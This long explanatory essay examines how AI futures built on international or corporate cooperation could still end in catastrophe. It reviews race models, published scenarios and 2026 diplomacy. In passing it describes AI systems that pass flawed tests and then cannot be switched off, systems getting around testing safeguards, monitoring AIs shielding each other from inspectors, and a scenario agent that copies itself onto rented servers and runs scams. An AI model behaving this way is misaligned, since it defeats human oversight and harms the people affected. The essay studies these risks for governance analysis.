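# How AI futures built on cooperation can still end in catastrophe

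## What is a cooperative AI future, and what counts as ending badly?

A cooperative AI future is one in which the leading states or AI companies agree on how to build or use AI and largely keep to the agreement. Writers on the dangers of AI usually contrast this future with a race, in which each developer gains by being first and so has a reason to spend less on safety. They mostly treat cooperation as the safe alternative. A smaller body of scenarios, models and historical comparisons covers cooperative futures that still end in catastrophe.

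Suppose the United States and China sign a treaty. Each caps the computing power that its companies may use to train a new AI system, each lets the other's inspectors into its data centres, and both agree to put no system into service until it has passed a common set of safety tests. Nobody cheats, and every inspection report is accurate. After ten years, a system passes the tests, and both countries hand it more and more work, including running power grids, planning defence and designing its own successors. But the tests had a gap, and the system pursues aims that nobody meant it to have. By the time officials in either capital notice, they can no longer switch it off.

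### Basic terms

The system in this story is misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its makers did not intend and would reject. Engineers train a modern AI system on huge amounts of data, reward some kinds of behaviour, and then watch what it does, rather than writing its goals line by line. A system can therefore behave well in testing for reasons that stop applying after its release. Testing can also fail more directly. In September 2026 a group of national leaders wrote in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), an appeal published by the President of the Republic of Finland, that capable AI systems had recently got around testing safeguards.

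Superintelligence is AI that is much better than the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. In September 2026, the American and Chinese presidents agreed to use "super intelligence", or SI, as their name for AI in general, so an official document about SI may concern ordinary software. An intelligence explosion is the very fast progress that results when AI systems do the research that improves AI, with each generation speeding up work on the next. Negotiators work at human speed, so a limit they revise once a year could be out of date within weeks during an intelligence explosion.

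Compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run AI, often counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. South Korean law, a Chinese standards framework and a draft bill in the US Congress all set their threshold for the most powerful systems at or near 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute, according to the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP) in *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026). A chip that performs a thousand trillion operations a second would take more than 3,000 years to do that many, while ten thousand such chips would take about four months. Treaty designers are interested in compute because large numbers of chips need buildings and electricity, which outsiders can see.

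Verification is how each party checks that the others are keeping an agreement. Inspectors might count chips, read power meters or examine records of training runs. These checks show whether the parties obey the rule, but not whether the rule guards against the right danger. The problem with the invented treaty above was that its rule did not.

### Four forms of cooperation

A treaty can slow AI development or halt work towards more capable systems altogether. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, has proposed a "verified slowdown" between the United States and China that would delay superintelligence to 2040, as Axios reported in *First look*. Under such a treaty, several developers remain, each working under limits.

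In a joint project, several states or companies build advanced AI in a single organisation. The usual comparison is with CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva that about two dozen states jointly fund and govern. Merging the competitors ends the race between them, but it also leaves no independent rival that might avoid the project's mistakes.

AI companies can also make agreements with each other, with or without government involvement. They might share findings about dangerous behaviour, delay a release, or agree on what to keep secret. Such an agreement may protect the public, but it may also become a cartel, which benefits its members by harming everyone outside it. States can form cartels as readily as companies can.

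Common standards are the least demanding form of cooperation. Developers still compete, but they accept the same rules about which systems need scrutiny and what tests come before release. The GCSP article describes an emerging version that combines a threshold somewhere between 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ FLOP with evidence of new capabilities. It also calls for tests for dangerous abilities before public release and reports of serious incidents within about 72 hours. Only some of these rules are binding. In June 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to design a voluntary scheme in which developers would give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before its release.

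Real proposals mix these forms. A slowdown treaty needs a common standard to define what it is slowing, and a joint project would probably need a treaty to stop anyone from building outside the project.

### Four bad endings

The catastrophic endings described below all involve lock-in, meaning they create a situation that is nearly impossible to reverse. A cyberattack that leaves a country without power for a month may kill thousands, but it is not a catastrophe in this sense because the survivors can rebuild and write better rules.

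Human extinction is the clearest example of a bad ending. In 2023, a group of scientists and public figures asked governments to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (Greminger, 2026) starts from that statement.

Under rule by AI systems, people survive, perhaps in comfort, but the systems make the important decisions and no human institution can overrule or remove them. This could happen through a seizure of power or through a long series of handovers, each sensible at the time.

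Success at alignment offers no protection against lasting rule by a few people, which requires AI that does exactly as it is told. Dictators have always depended on soldiers, officials and workers who might refuse an order or stay at home, and AI systems able to do those jobs would remove that check. In November 2026, António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, spoke of "the biggest transfer of power in the history of humankind", from states to a small number of companies and persons, in remarks that allAfrica (2026) carried from the UN's news service.

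The last ending is the permanent loss of much of what the future could have held. Suppose every government agreed, for good safety reasons, to forbid any AI more capable than that of 2026, and enforced the ban so well that no later generation could lift it. If researchers could have made more capable AI safe by 2060, and it would have ended most disease, the ban would do enormous damage that nobody would ever see. A world order that made one generation's moral mistakes permanent would do the same kind of damage. This ending is harder to establish than the others because it requires comparing what happened with what could have happened, and people disagree about how good the alternative would have been.

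Governments do not worry about all four endings equally. The GCSP article lists the extreme risks that policymakers in very different countries increasingly agree on: escalating cyberattacks, help with biological and chemical weapons, mass persuasion, and autonomous systems that their operators cannot control. It does not list lasting rule by a few people separately.

### Absent, broken and kept agreements

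Two kinds of story are easily confused with cooperative failure. In the first, cooperation never begins, and disaster follows when rivals race and one of them cuts a corner. Such stories are a reason to seek an agreement. In the second, the parties sign an agreement that later collapses because one of them cheats or withdraws. Most of these stories are arguments against defection (breaking an agreement for advantage), not against cooperation itself. They are relevant to cooperative failure only if the agreement made the outcome worse than it would have been without one, for instance if both sides stockpiled chips during a halt and switched them all on the day it ended.

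The central cases are agreements that hold while the outcome is still catastrophic. To identify them, we can ask whether the catastrophe would have happened even if every party had kept every clause to the letter. If so, the agreement failed while working as designed, as the treaty in the opening example did. Otherwise, the failure was one of compliance.

Even then, the agreement's role can vary. It may have caused the catastrophe, as when a joint project gives its directors a power that no single company would have had. It may have removed a protection that competition provided, such as a rival's differently built system that did not share the fault. Or it may have made no difference, because the same flawed system would have spread just as far in a race. In that case the agreement was insufficient, which is a much weaker criticism than calling it harmful.

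A bad ending under cooperation does not show that racing would have been safer. Which path is safer depends on how likely each is to fail, and a single vivid story about either one is little evidence of that. If, hypothetically, races ended in catastrophe half the time and agreements that were kept did so one time in ten, cooperation would be much safer, but its failures would still be worth studying.

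Cooperation here means cooperation among people. AI systems may also cooperate with one another, whether or not people do. A research field called cooperative AI studies how to make AI systems' dealings with each other and with humans go well. Two governments might be bitter rivals while their AI systems coordinate against both of them. Or governments might keep a treaty while the AI systems that monitor it shield each other from human inspectors. The second case is a bad future, but it still counts as cooperative because the human agreement has held.

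### How much cooperation exists in late 2026

As of early December 2026, the world has the beginnings of common standards, several promises to talk, and some narrow coordination between companies. The United States and China have not agreed to slow down, and the leading developers are not merging into a joint project.

During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in late September, though, the two powers set up a Super Intelligence Dialogue and agreed to open a channel for AI incidents. Stan (2026) pointed out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House did not define an incident. Its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that the talks must not drift towards "global governance". In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told an audience in New York that the two sides would exchange practices for testing advanced models before release.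 The plan included no commitment to slow development, according to ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

Donald Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (Reuters, carried by AsiaOne as *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Earlier that week, the US Commerce Department had tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad. Bessent saw no conflict between the agreement and the competition. The presidents are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

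The leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission have gone further on paper. Their September appeal calls for mandatory testing of the most advanced models and raises the possibility of an international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*).

President Emmanuel Macron hosted the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) gave the first list of signatories, with six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. A day later, the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. By 23 November, Macron put the count at 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI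 leaders. The United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed when Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026) covered the meeting, although Bessent had joined the discussion.

Signatories of the Paris Call promise a common framework for evaluating advanced models, faster sharing of alerts about serious incidents, and protected channels for whistleblowers. Developers promise to build ways to shut down their models, including during training and internal use. But signatories accepted no shared limit beyond which a developer must stop, and they set no deadlines or penalties. Developers will support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The Dutch text lists verification among the matters that need immediate results, but gives no signatory a right to inspect another. The Canadian version from the day before does not include the word "verification".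 The French safety group CeSIA said that the declaration lacked teeth. The declaration does not mention concentration of power.

On 23 November, at the close of an AI safety summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, Guterres called on member states to begin discussions on a broader, multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with shared safety measures, common approaches to testing and independent oversight of advanced models. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported that he wanted the framework within a year. The next day he told the Security Council that countries should agree on common baselines for the most advanced systems and common ways to verify risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). His term ends in December, so a successor will have to pursue the proposal.

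The clearest recent case of cooperation between rival companies is narrow and practical. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI published a joint statement about weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, which each had found separately while testing unreleased models. They had reported the findings to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) reports that both companies will move their own systems to newer encryption standards by the middle of 2027, years earlier than planned. Both are also restricting access to the research (Ma, 2026), but neither committed to building less capable models.

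## Why is cooperation usually treated as the safe side?

The usual case for cooperating on AI starts from the harm that a race does and concludes that an agreement would be safer. Getting from one to the other takes four premises:

1. Racing makes developers skimp on safety.
2. Cooperation removes the race.
3. Developers who have enough time will find and fix the flaws in their systems.
4. Cooperation adds no comparable danger of its own.

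If only the first two premises are true, cooperating developers have more time and less reason to hurry. That makes people safer only if developers can use the time to build systems that work as intended, and if the arrangement that provides the time does not create another route to catastrophe. These last two premises are the ones writers argue for least, and formal models of AI races mostly include them as assumptions.

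### A strong case for restraint

Supporters of a race to build superintelligence believe that the first state to succeed would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and chiefly concerned with survival. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts these beliefs for the sake of argument, but argues that they make a race self-defeating, because the winner would have to get past three dangers in turn.

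A rival that expects an AI project to take away its nuclear deterrent has good reason to attack data centres and chip factories before the project finishes. Hiding the project would be hard, since it would need huge buildings, a lot of electricity and well-known researchers. If the project survives, its makers may lose control of the system. A system that can suddenly outmatch every army and every other AI must have improved very fast, which leaves little time to develop ways of controlling it. If they keep control, the few people who direct the system have the same overwhelming advantage over their own country's courts, legislature and army.

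Supporters of racing often describe the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing no matter what the other does. Katzke and Futerman think it is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does too. In their table of payoffs, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0.

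With these payoffs, a state needs very little trust in its rival to justify holding back. If it believes its rival will hold back with probability p, it can expect 10p from holding back and 2p + (1 − p) from racing. Holding back is better whenever p is above one ninth, or about 11%. This supports Katzke and Futerman's claim that verification could be far from perfect and still sustain an agreement.

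But the confidence a state needs depends mostly on the payoff of 10 for mutual restraint, which Katzke and Futerman assign without deriving. If mutual restraint were worth 3, a state would need to be more than 50% confident that its rival would also hold back. If it were worth less than 2, the trust dilemma would turn back into a prisoner's dilemma. Whether states can reach a cooperative future therefore depends partly on how good that future would be, but the paper is mostly about how bad the race is.

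### Does racing make developers careless?

The first premise has the most evidence, although some advocates simply assume it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), another recent case for cooperation, states that a central assumption of its arguments is that racing increases various risks. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) gives the usual reasons: a race would shorten the time for alignment research, draw money and people away from it, and make it harder for the United States and China to collaborate on it.

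In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Miles Brundage describes how AI companies behave. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each stated in their safety policies at the time that they might relax their safeguards if others did. Outside testers typically had days or weeks with a new model, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes held a model back for many months. Better testing methods may explain part of the change, but Brundage doubts they explain all of it, because companies kept releasing models with faults they knew about or could easily have found.

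Experimental evidence is thinner. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) paired up volunteers who chose in each round between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe choices also added to the player's risk of a setback, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The results supported neither of the two preregistered hypotheses. Players facing a 90% maximum were no more careful than those facing 60%, and a player's general taste for risk did not predict unsafe choices.

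In a further exploratory analysis of 338 players, people were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had done so, and those who were behind chose it more often than those who were ahead. This fits the idea of a race to the bottom. However, every pair in the experiment was competing, so the results cannot show how much safer the same people would be without a race. The setback also hurt only the player who had taken the risk, while an AI disaster could hurt everyone.

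### The Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) is an early formal model of how competition makes AI developers less careful. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a random capability c between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. Once a team has won, the risk depends only on that team's safety level. Its system works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

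Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. A team with e = 0 does not mind who wins, while a team with e = 1 considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. The argument then runs as follows:

- A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ.
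- Winning, compared with letting an equally careful rival win, is worth s × e, so the expected gain is εse/µ.
- With n teams, the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case its system is now riskier by ε. The expected loss is ε/n.
- Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, at s = µ/(en), or at full safety if that figure comes to more than 1.

When two teams race with µ = 1 and enmity e = 1, both settle at a safety level of 0.5 and half of all races end in disaster. With five such teams, the safety level falls to 0.2 and 80% of races end in disaster. If two teams have an enmity of only 0.5, they take full precautions and no races end in disaster. Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommend building trust, sharing discoveries and merging teams into joint projects.

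The most surprising result in "Racing to the Precipice" is that AI teams can be more dangerous when they know more about capabilities. Suppose two teams have full enmity, meaning each considers losing to the other as bad as a disaster, and µ, which measures how much capability matters relative to skimping on safety, is 2. According to the model's formulas, the risk of disaster is zero when nobody knows any team's capability, 33% when each team knows only its own, and 42% when every team's capability is public. A team that knows it is weak will take more risks to catch up, and a leader that can see a rival close behind will cut safety to stay in front. Ignorance is always safest in this model, but public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge if enmity is low and capability matters little.

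Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, used a related model and reached a more favourable view of openness. In their model, rivals compete less if they learn that they are far apart, but cut safety sharply if they learn that they are close. On balance, public information is less risky than private information unless a small lead almost guarantees victory. Whether transparency between AI developers makes a race safer therefore depends on how close they find they are and how much a narrow lead is worth.

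The model assumes, rather than tests, that full cooperation is safe. The chance of disaster is 1 − s, and full safety means s = 1, so a fully careful team never has a disaster. Any agreement that led every team to take full precautions would therefore eliminate the risk. This is a reasonable simplification for studying how competition affects care, and the results about competition do not depend on it. Suppose that even a fully careful team succeeded only 70% of the time. Every payoff would shrink in the same proportion, so the teams would choose the same safety levels, but perfect cooperation would end in disaster 30% of the time.

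The model also leaves out lasting tyranny, so a team that builds a working system and uses it to rule everyone else counts as a success.

### Does an agreement end the race?

Whether cooperation ends the race depends on what the parties agree to. On 29 September 2026, six companies (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary promise of safety controls and audits. It sets no limit on the speed of development. Gan (2026) argues in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* that the companies could honour the accord completely and still race, because each would gain as much as before from going faster.

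Gan models three AI companies during a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. He takes his starting figures from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, in which a full-speed race lasts 18 months and has a 75% chance of catastrophe. A binding common rule on how much compute goes into making AI more capable would stretch the period to 69 months and cut the risk to 6%. These figures are illustrative, not estimates of the real risk.

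In the model, the large benefit comes from an agreement that binds everyone and lasts for years, and weaker arrangements achieve much less. If one company slows to the agreed pace alone, its rivals cut the share of compute they spend on capability research only from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. With a common rule that can delay the end of the period by at most a year, the risk is 47%.

Rivals might also restrain themselves without an outside authority. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor also paused, and he answered "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement was very hard to reach. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes this exchange and describes how two companies might behave when each would stop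 if the other did. Both stop at a definite point if each can see immediately that the other has stopped, but they may race until disaster strikes if each finds out only after a long delay.

When the companies trust each other moderately, faster detection can at first make them less likely to stop, because each would rather wait for proof that its rival has stopped. Detection has to become faster still before stopping sustains itself.

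A second model, in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), has two companies that can speed up or slow down at any time. When the risk of disaster is low, racing is the only stable pattern among strategies that depend on the current state of the race. When the risk is high, only mutual restraint is stable, and at intermediate risk either can persist. Hidden progress makes restraint harder because a company can build a lead before its rival can respond.

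States could also trade knowledge for restraint. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) study a pact in which the leading state shares some discoveries and the lagging state gives up one kind of technology in return. The pact can hold without outside enforcement, but when technological leadership is very valuable, the pact prevents a race only if the gap between the two states is neither too small nor too large.

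Researchers have worked out in some detail when cooperation can remove a race between AI developers, but they have given far less attention to what developers would achieve with the extra time.

### Would more time fix the flaws?

Most of these models assume that AI will become safe to develop if developers wait. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the safety threshold rises at a fixed speed whatever the companies do, and neither company runs any risk as long as both stay at or below it. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which models a race between two states, also assumes that the states' actions don't affect the rate of safety learning, and lists this among its limitations. Modellers have good reasons to simplify in this way, but a model that assumes safety will reliably improve can't be used to test whether it will.

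Gan's model lets us see how much depends on the assumption. In the model, safety knowledge builds up month by month, and each addition lowers the danger at every later stage. To set the rate, Gan takes another judgement from the AI Futures Project, that a strict safety regime could reduce the risk from 75% to 40%, and treats that reduction as the effect of a 12-month pause. He also assumes that safety learning would continue at half its normal rate with no computing power devoted to it.

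If safety research is a quarter less productive than Gan assumes, the risk under the common rule rises only from about 6% to 7%, partly because the companies then slow down even more. But if the research produces nothing, extra months only add exposure to dangerous systems, and companies wouldn't slow down, whether they were racing or following a common rule.

More time gives some reason for optimism, because engineers usually learn how a new machine fails and then make it safer. But they learn mostly from failures that they can see and survive. A misaligned system that behaves well in every test gives them little to learn from, and they might not survive its first visible failure. If the tests all share the same blind spot, ten more years of testing may mostly increase confidence in the system rather than its safety. More time would still help if researchers used it to discover that the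 tests were inadequate. How likely that is depends on facts about AI systems that no model of competition includes.

Even real improvements in safety can backfire. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, model two states that can deploy a technology immediately or wait until they understand it better. The most powerful version available gives a state its best chance of winning but poses the greatest danger to both. Making this version safer lowers the risk of each use, but also tempts states to use it when they would otherwise have held back. Economists call this risk compensation, as when a driver goes faster after fitting better brakes.

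In one example from Stafford and colleagues, enmity between two states is fairly low, and a state risks causing a disaster each time it uses its most powerful version of the technology. If the chance of disaster is above about 20%, both states can settle into a cautious pattern. Below about 17%, they always deploy the most powerful version they have. Safety research that cut this chance from 21% to 16% would therefore raise the overall risk of disaster. Larger improvements eventually make everyone safer, but they have to be larger still when enmity is low, so friendlier relations do not solve the problem. Stafford and colleagues also assume that a state which fully masters the technology cannot cause a disaster, so here too the danger ends with enough knowledge.

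Gan found a milder version of the same effect. When safety research becomes more productive, racing companies speed up and lose 26–34% of the benefit. Companies under a common rule speed up too, but their risk still falls. A well-designed agreement might therefore limit risk compensation, as long as the parties restrict how fast they trade safety gains for speed.

### Does cooperation bring dangers of its own?

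People who treat cooperation as the safe side usually assume, without saying so, that it adds no comparable danger. Katzke and Futerman count concentration of power as one of the three dangers of racing, and they say the haste and secrecy that racing requires make it worse. But most of their argument applies to any group that controls superintelligence, even one that built it slowly and openly. An international project would give its directors the same control, perhaps with no independent rival left to resist them.

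Katzke and Futerman have a good reply, which is that they want an agreement not to build superintelligence. If nobody has such a system, nobody can use it to rule. Their proposal also depends less on developers finding every flaw. But it has drawbacks and dangers of its own, including the powers that inspectors would need and the possibility that a temporary ban becomes permanent. Katzke and Futerman discuss the risk that inspections will expose military secrets, but they do not compare the wider political dangers of a lasting ban with those of a race.

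Gan's model leaves out such dangers in another way. The common rule that yields a 6% risk maximises the companies' combined payoff, which excludes customers and the losses that a catastrophe would impose on everyone else. Gan acknowledges this and warns that his model does not prove that an exemption from competition law would be harmless.

Sarah Kreps directly challenges the premise that cooperation is the safe side in the opening argument of the collection by Kreps and colleagues. She thinks the most dangerous time is the uncertain period before very capable AI arrives, when states cannot tell what their rivals have or intend. Prolonging that period gives them more time to misread one another and go to war by mistake, so a fast and visible race could be more stable than a slow and secretive one.

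Her argument identifies a real drawback of delay, but much of it depends on whether each side can see what the other is doing, not on speed. A slowdown with good verification would also make that possible. She is writing about stability between states, and a quick race that avoided war might still end with a misaligned system.

### A break-even calculation

An example with made-up figures shows how the four premises fit together. Suppose a fully careful team has a 70% chance of building a system that works as intended. Cooperation allows full care, while racing reduces care to 60% of that level and lowers the chance of success in proportion, to 0.7 × 0.6 = 42%. If every failure leads to disaster, the chance of disaster is 30% with cooperation and 58% with racing.

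If 10% of racing's successes end in tyranny, meaning lasting rule by a few people, and we count that as being as bad as a disaster, then racing has a good outcome 37.8% of the time (0.42 × 0.9). If a share t of cooperation's successes end in tyranny, cooperation has a good outcome 0.7 × (1 − t) of the time. The two are equal when t is 46%, so cooperation would still be the better choice if its successes were four times as likely as racing's to end in tyranny.

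If alignment is instead so easy that a fully careful team always succeeds, and racing reduces care only to 0.95, then racing has a good outcome 85.5% of the time and the break-even share falls to 14.5%. The table also shows the effects of changing other assumptions in the first case.

| Assumption | Disaster with racing | Disaster with cooperation | Tyranny share at which cooperation stops being better |
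|---|---|---|---|
| First case | 58% | 30% | 46% |
| Alignment is easy | 5% | 0% | 14.5% |
| Cooperation raises care only to 0.8 | 58% | 44% | 32.5% |
| Cooperation does not raise care above the racing level | 58% | 58% | 10% |
| Half of racing's successes end in tyranny | 58% | 30% | 70% |
| Tyranny is half as bad as disaster | 58% | 30% | 86% |

The 70% doesn't affect the break-even share, because it multiplies both sides of the comparison and cancels out. The break-even share depends on how many projects fail because of racing but would have succeeded with more patience. If alignment is easy, there are few such failures for cooperation to prevent, and even a modest risk of tyranny can outweigh the benefit. It can be reasonable to accept a considerable political risk if racing causes many of them.

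This helps explain why people can agree about the dangers of racing and still disagree about cooperation. Suppose two people both think that 25% of a joint project's successes would end in tyranny. The one who believes the figures in the first case should favour the project, while the one who believes alignment is easy should oppose it. More evidence that racing companies cut corners would not settle their argument unless it also showed how often cutting corners leads to disaster.

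Katzke and Futerman would probably reject the 10% figure for racing, because they think liberal democracy would be unlikely to survive even a race that the United States won. If half of racing's successes end in tyranny, the break-even share rises to 70%, or to 52.5% when alignment is easy. The calculation also ignores the risk that racing leads to war, which they consider serious. Including it would favour cooperation further. But if developers become no more careful or skilful with the extra time an agreement gives them, cooperation is better only if it leads to tyranny less often than racing does.

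### Other reasons for the habit

Experience with weapons treaties shapes how people write about AI. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025), a short version of Katzke and Futerman's paper, begins with the atomic bomb and the Cuban missile crisis. It ends by suggesting an organisation like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites.

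That record is less encouraging than the comparison implies. Katzke and Futerman draw on work by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because inspections thorough enough to prove compliance often reveal enough to threaten a state's security. Katzke and Futerman concede that, for this reason, arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, but they expect a treaty on superintelligence to do better because superintelligence would need enormous data centres and no economy depends on it yet. In any case, nuclear treaties cover weapons that operate only on human orders, so we could learn little from even a perfect record about how to make an AI system pursue the right goals.

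The habit of offering readers two futures is also well documented. Katzke and Futerman, for example, present the choice between racing and cooperating to reduce risks as the central question in the geopolitics of superintelligence. When a chart has a racing branch that ends in disaster, the cooperation branch can look safe merely by contrast. This contrast has plausibly influenced what readers believe, but that is conjecture.

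The pleasant associations of the word "cooperation" may also help persuade people that it is safe, though this is conjecture. Armstrong and colleagues use those associations when they write that "Friendly teams make friendly AIs." In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose that leading states and companies agree on standards that make military AI distinguishable from civilian AI. They chose a much less attractive name, "AI cartel", for the group that would enforce these standards.

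## How do cooperative branches end in published scenarios and exercises?

Published scenarios only partly support the idea that writers treat cooperation as safe. In four sets of AI scenarios from 2025 and 2026, no agreement among people leads to extinction or to rule by AI systems, and the worst outcomes all follow races. But few of the cooperative endings are happy, and almost no scenario includes an agreement that holds while the AI systems it covers turn out to be misaligned.

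### Six works compared

The most detailed set of scenarios comes from the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank. Its *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) contains five stories about the coming years, each with two endings. The stories differ in how fast AI progresses and how far a few developers dominate it.

The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) is a planning tool for British officials. Its five scenarios combine six uncertainties, including global cooperation, each scored from 1 to 5.

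*AI National Security Scenarios* (Cass-Beggs and da Mota, 2026) reports on a workshop in Ottawa in March 2025, where about 30 security officials, AI researchers and industry representatives discussed futures for 2030. The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, ran the workshop with the Canadian government's Privy Council Office. The organisers chose five of the 30 possible combinations of AI progress (five levels), human control (two levels) and number of leading developers (three options).

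*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes four ways governments might respond to advanced AI. It was written by the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction.

The AI Futures Project wrote the other two works. Its head, Daniel Kokotajlo, told the law and national security publication Lawfare that *AI 2027* is a "scenario forecast", which follows one possible future month by month. *AI 2040: Plan A* sets out a course the group recommends.

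| Scenario set | Date | What varies | Who cooperates | How the cooperative branch ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Özcan and colleagues | July 2025 | Speed of progress; concentration of development | States in three of ten endings, companies in a fourth | A prosperous licensing system; a return to rivalry; a tense truce; companies that can overrule governments |
| Government Office for Science | June 2026 | Capability, access, security, adoption, job losses, cooperation | Allied states, in one of five scenarios | An economic boom and mostly secure systems, with doubts about compliance |
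| Cass-Beggs and da Mota | 2026 | Capability, human control, number of leading developers | Nobody, in the five main scenarios | No such ending; cooperation appears as a remedy |
| MIRI's team | May 2025 | The response of governments | Most of the world, in one of four scenarios | A halt that may last decades, with the next step left open |
| *AI 2027* | April 2025 | One decision, leading to two endings | The United States and China, in both endings | Extinction in one, survival in the other |
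| *AI 2040: Plan A* | 2026 | Nothing; a single recommended course | The United States and China | Superintelligence delayed to 2040 |

### One agreement, two endings

The fullest account of a cooperative future is "Diplomacy", one of the five stories by Özcan and colleagues. In late 2027, an AI agent called Nova copies itself onto rented servers and makes about $140,000, mostly from scams and theft, before its maker shuts it down. In response, governments hold a summit, where they pool money for alignment research and begin planning an inspection agency. In 2029, the American and Chinese presidents agree that both countries may keep developing more capable AI in private but will not let their companies release such models to the public. They also ban freely downloadable models trained with more than 10²⁷ FLOP.

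In the ending called "Licensed Utopia", the joint research produces a highly accurate way to detect whether an AI system is being deceptive and, six months later, a general method for correcting systems that secretly work against their makers. The United States, China, the European Union and dozens of other countries then sign a treaty under which companies need a licence to build advanced AI. Licensed companies accept audits and inspections and pay a 25% tax, and treaty members share the revenue. The companies' models must stay below a capability ceiling, which members can raise each year by a supermajority.

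By 2032 the world economy is growing at 7% a year. Unemployment is rising in places with weak labour protection, and many people worry about the power of the few licensed firms. A country outside the treaty has tried to steal a model and has blackmailed two researchers into handing over secrets. The story stops there without a catastrophe, so readers never learn whether the firms' power becomes permanent.

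"Unstable Pause" starts from the same bargain but goes worse. The ban on public release holds for more than two years, which keeps universities and safety institutes outside the United States from studying the newest models. They have to test their ideas on older systems that may be too simple to hide deceptive behaviour. Meanwhile, developers adopt designs that no longer reason in readable text, so even the people with access understand less of what their systems are doing.

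In July 2031 the head of the leading American company persuades a new president to loosen the limits. The United States lets a fleet of AI researchers work inside sealed government data centres for a year, and China does the same within days. Both governments call these pilots confidence-building measures, but their generals treat them as a race. The story ends with the two countries competing again and alignment still unsolved.

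Part of this failure comes from the agreement itself, since outside researchers would have lost access to the newest models even if both countries had kept every clause. The final part happens because both governments loosen the agreement. Among the scenarios in the four sets, "Unstable Pause" comes closest to showing a kept agreement that makes people less safe, and it ends before anyone finds out how dangerous the new systems are.

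### Truces and corporate pacts

Özcan and colleagues also give their "Arms Race" story a cooperative ending, "Multipolar World", in which the United States and China come close to nuclear war over Taiwan and then agree to pause some military AI programmes. Outside auditors watch the main data centres and chip factories, but they can't reliably tell ordinary commercial use from secret training. Governments therefore restrict commercial AI as well, and markets fall further. Every new crisis gives the monitoring body more power. The European Union, which is central to enforcement, argues that it needs advanced AI of its own to understand what it is monitoring. The world settles into three suspicious blocs that avoid war but live under constant threat of it.

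Of the ten endings, "Silicon Blackmail" most clearly shows cooperation between companies leading to concentration of power. Three American firms control about 85% of the world market for advanced AI. When the European Union tries to tighten its data protection rules, they jointly warn that they may cut their services or leave. The EU backs down, and several American states soon face similar threats. By 2029 elections still take place, but legislators write laws to avoid provoking the companies.

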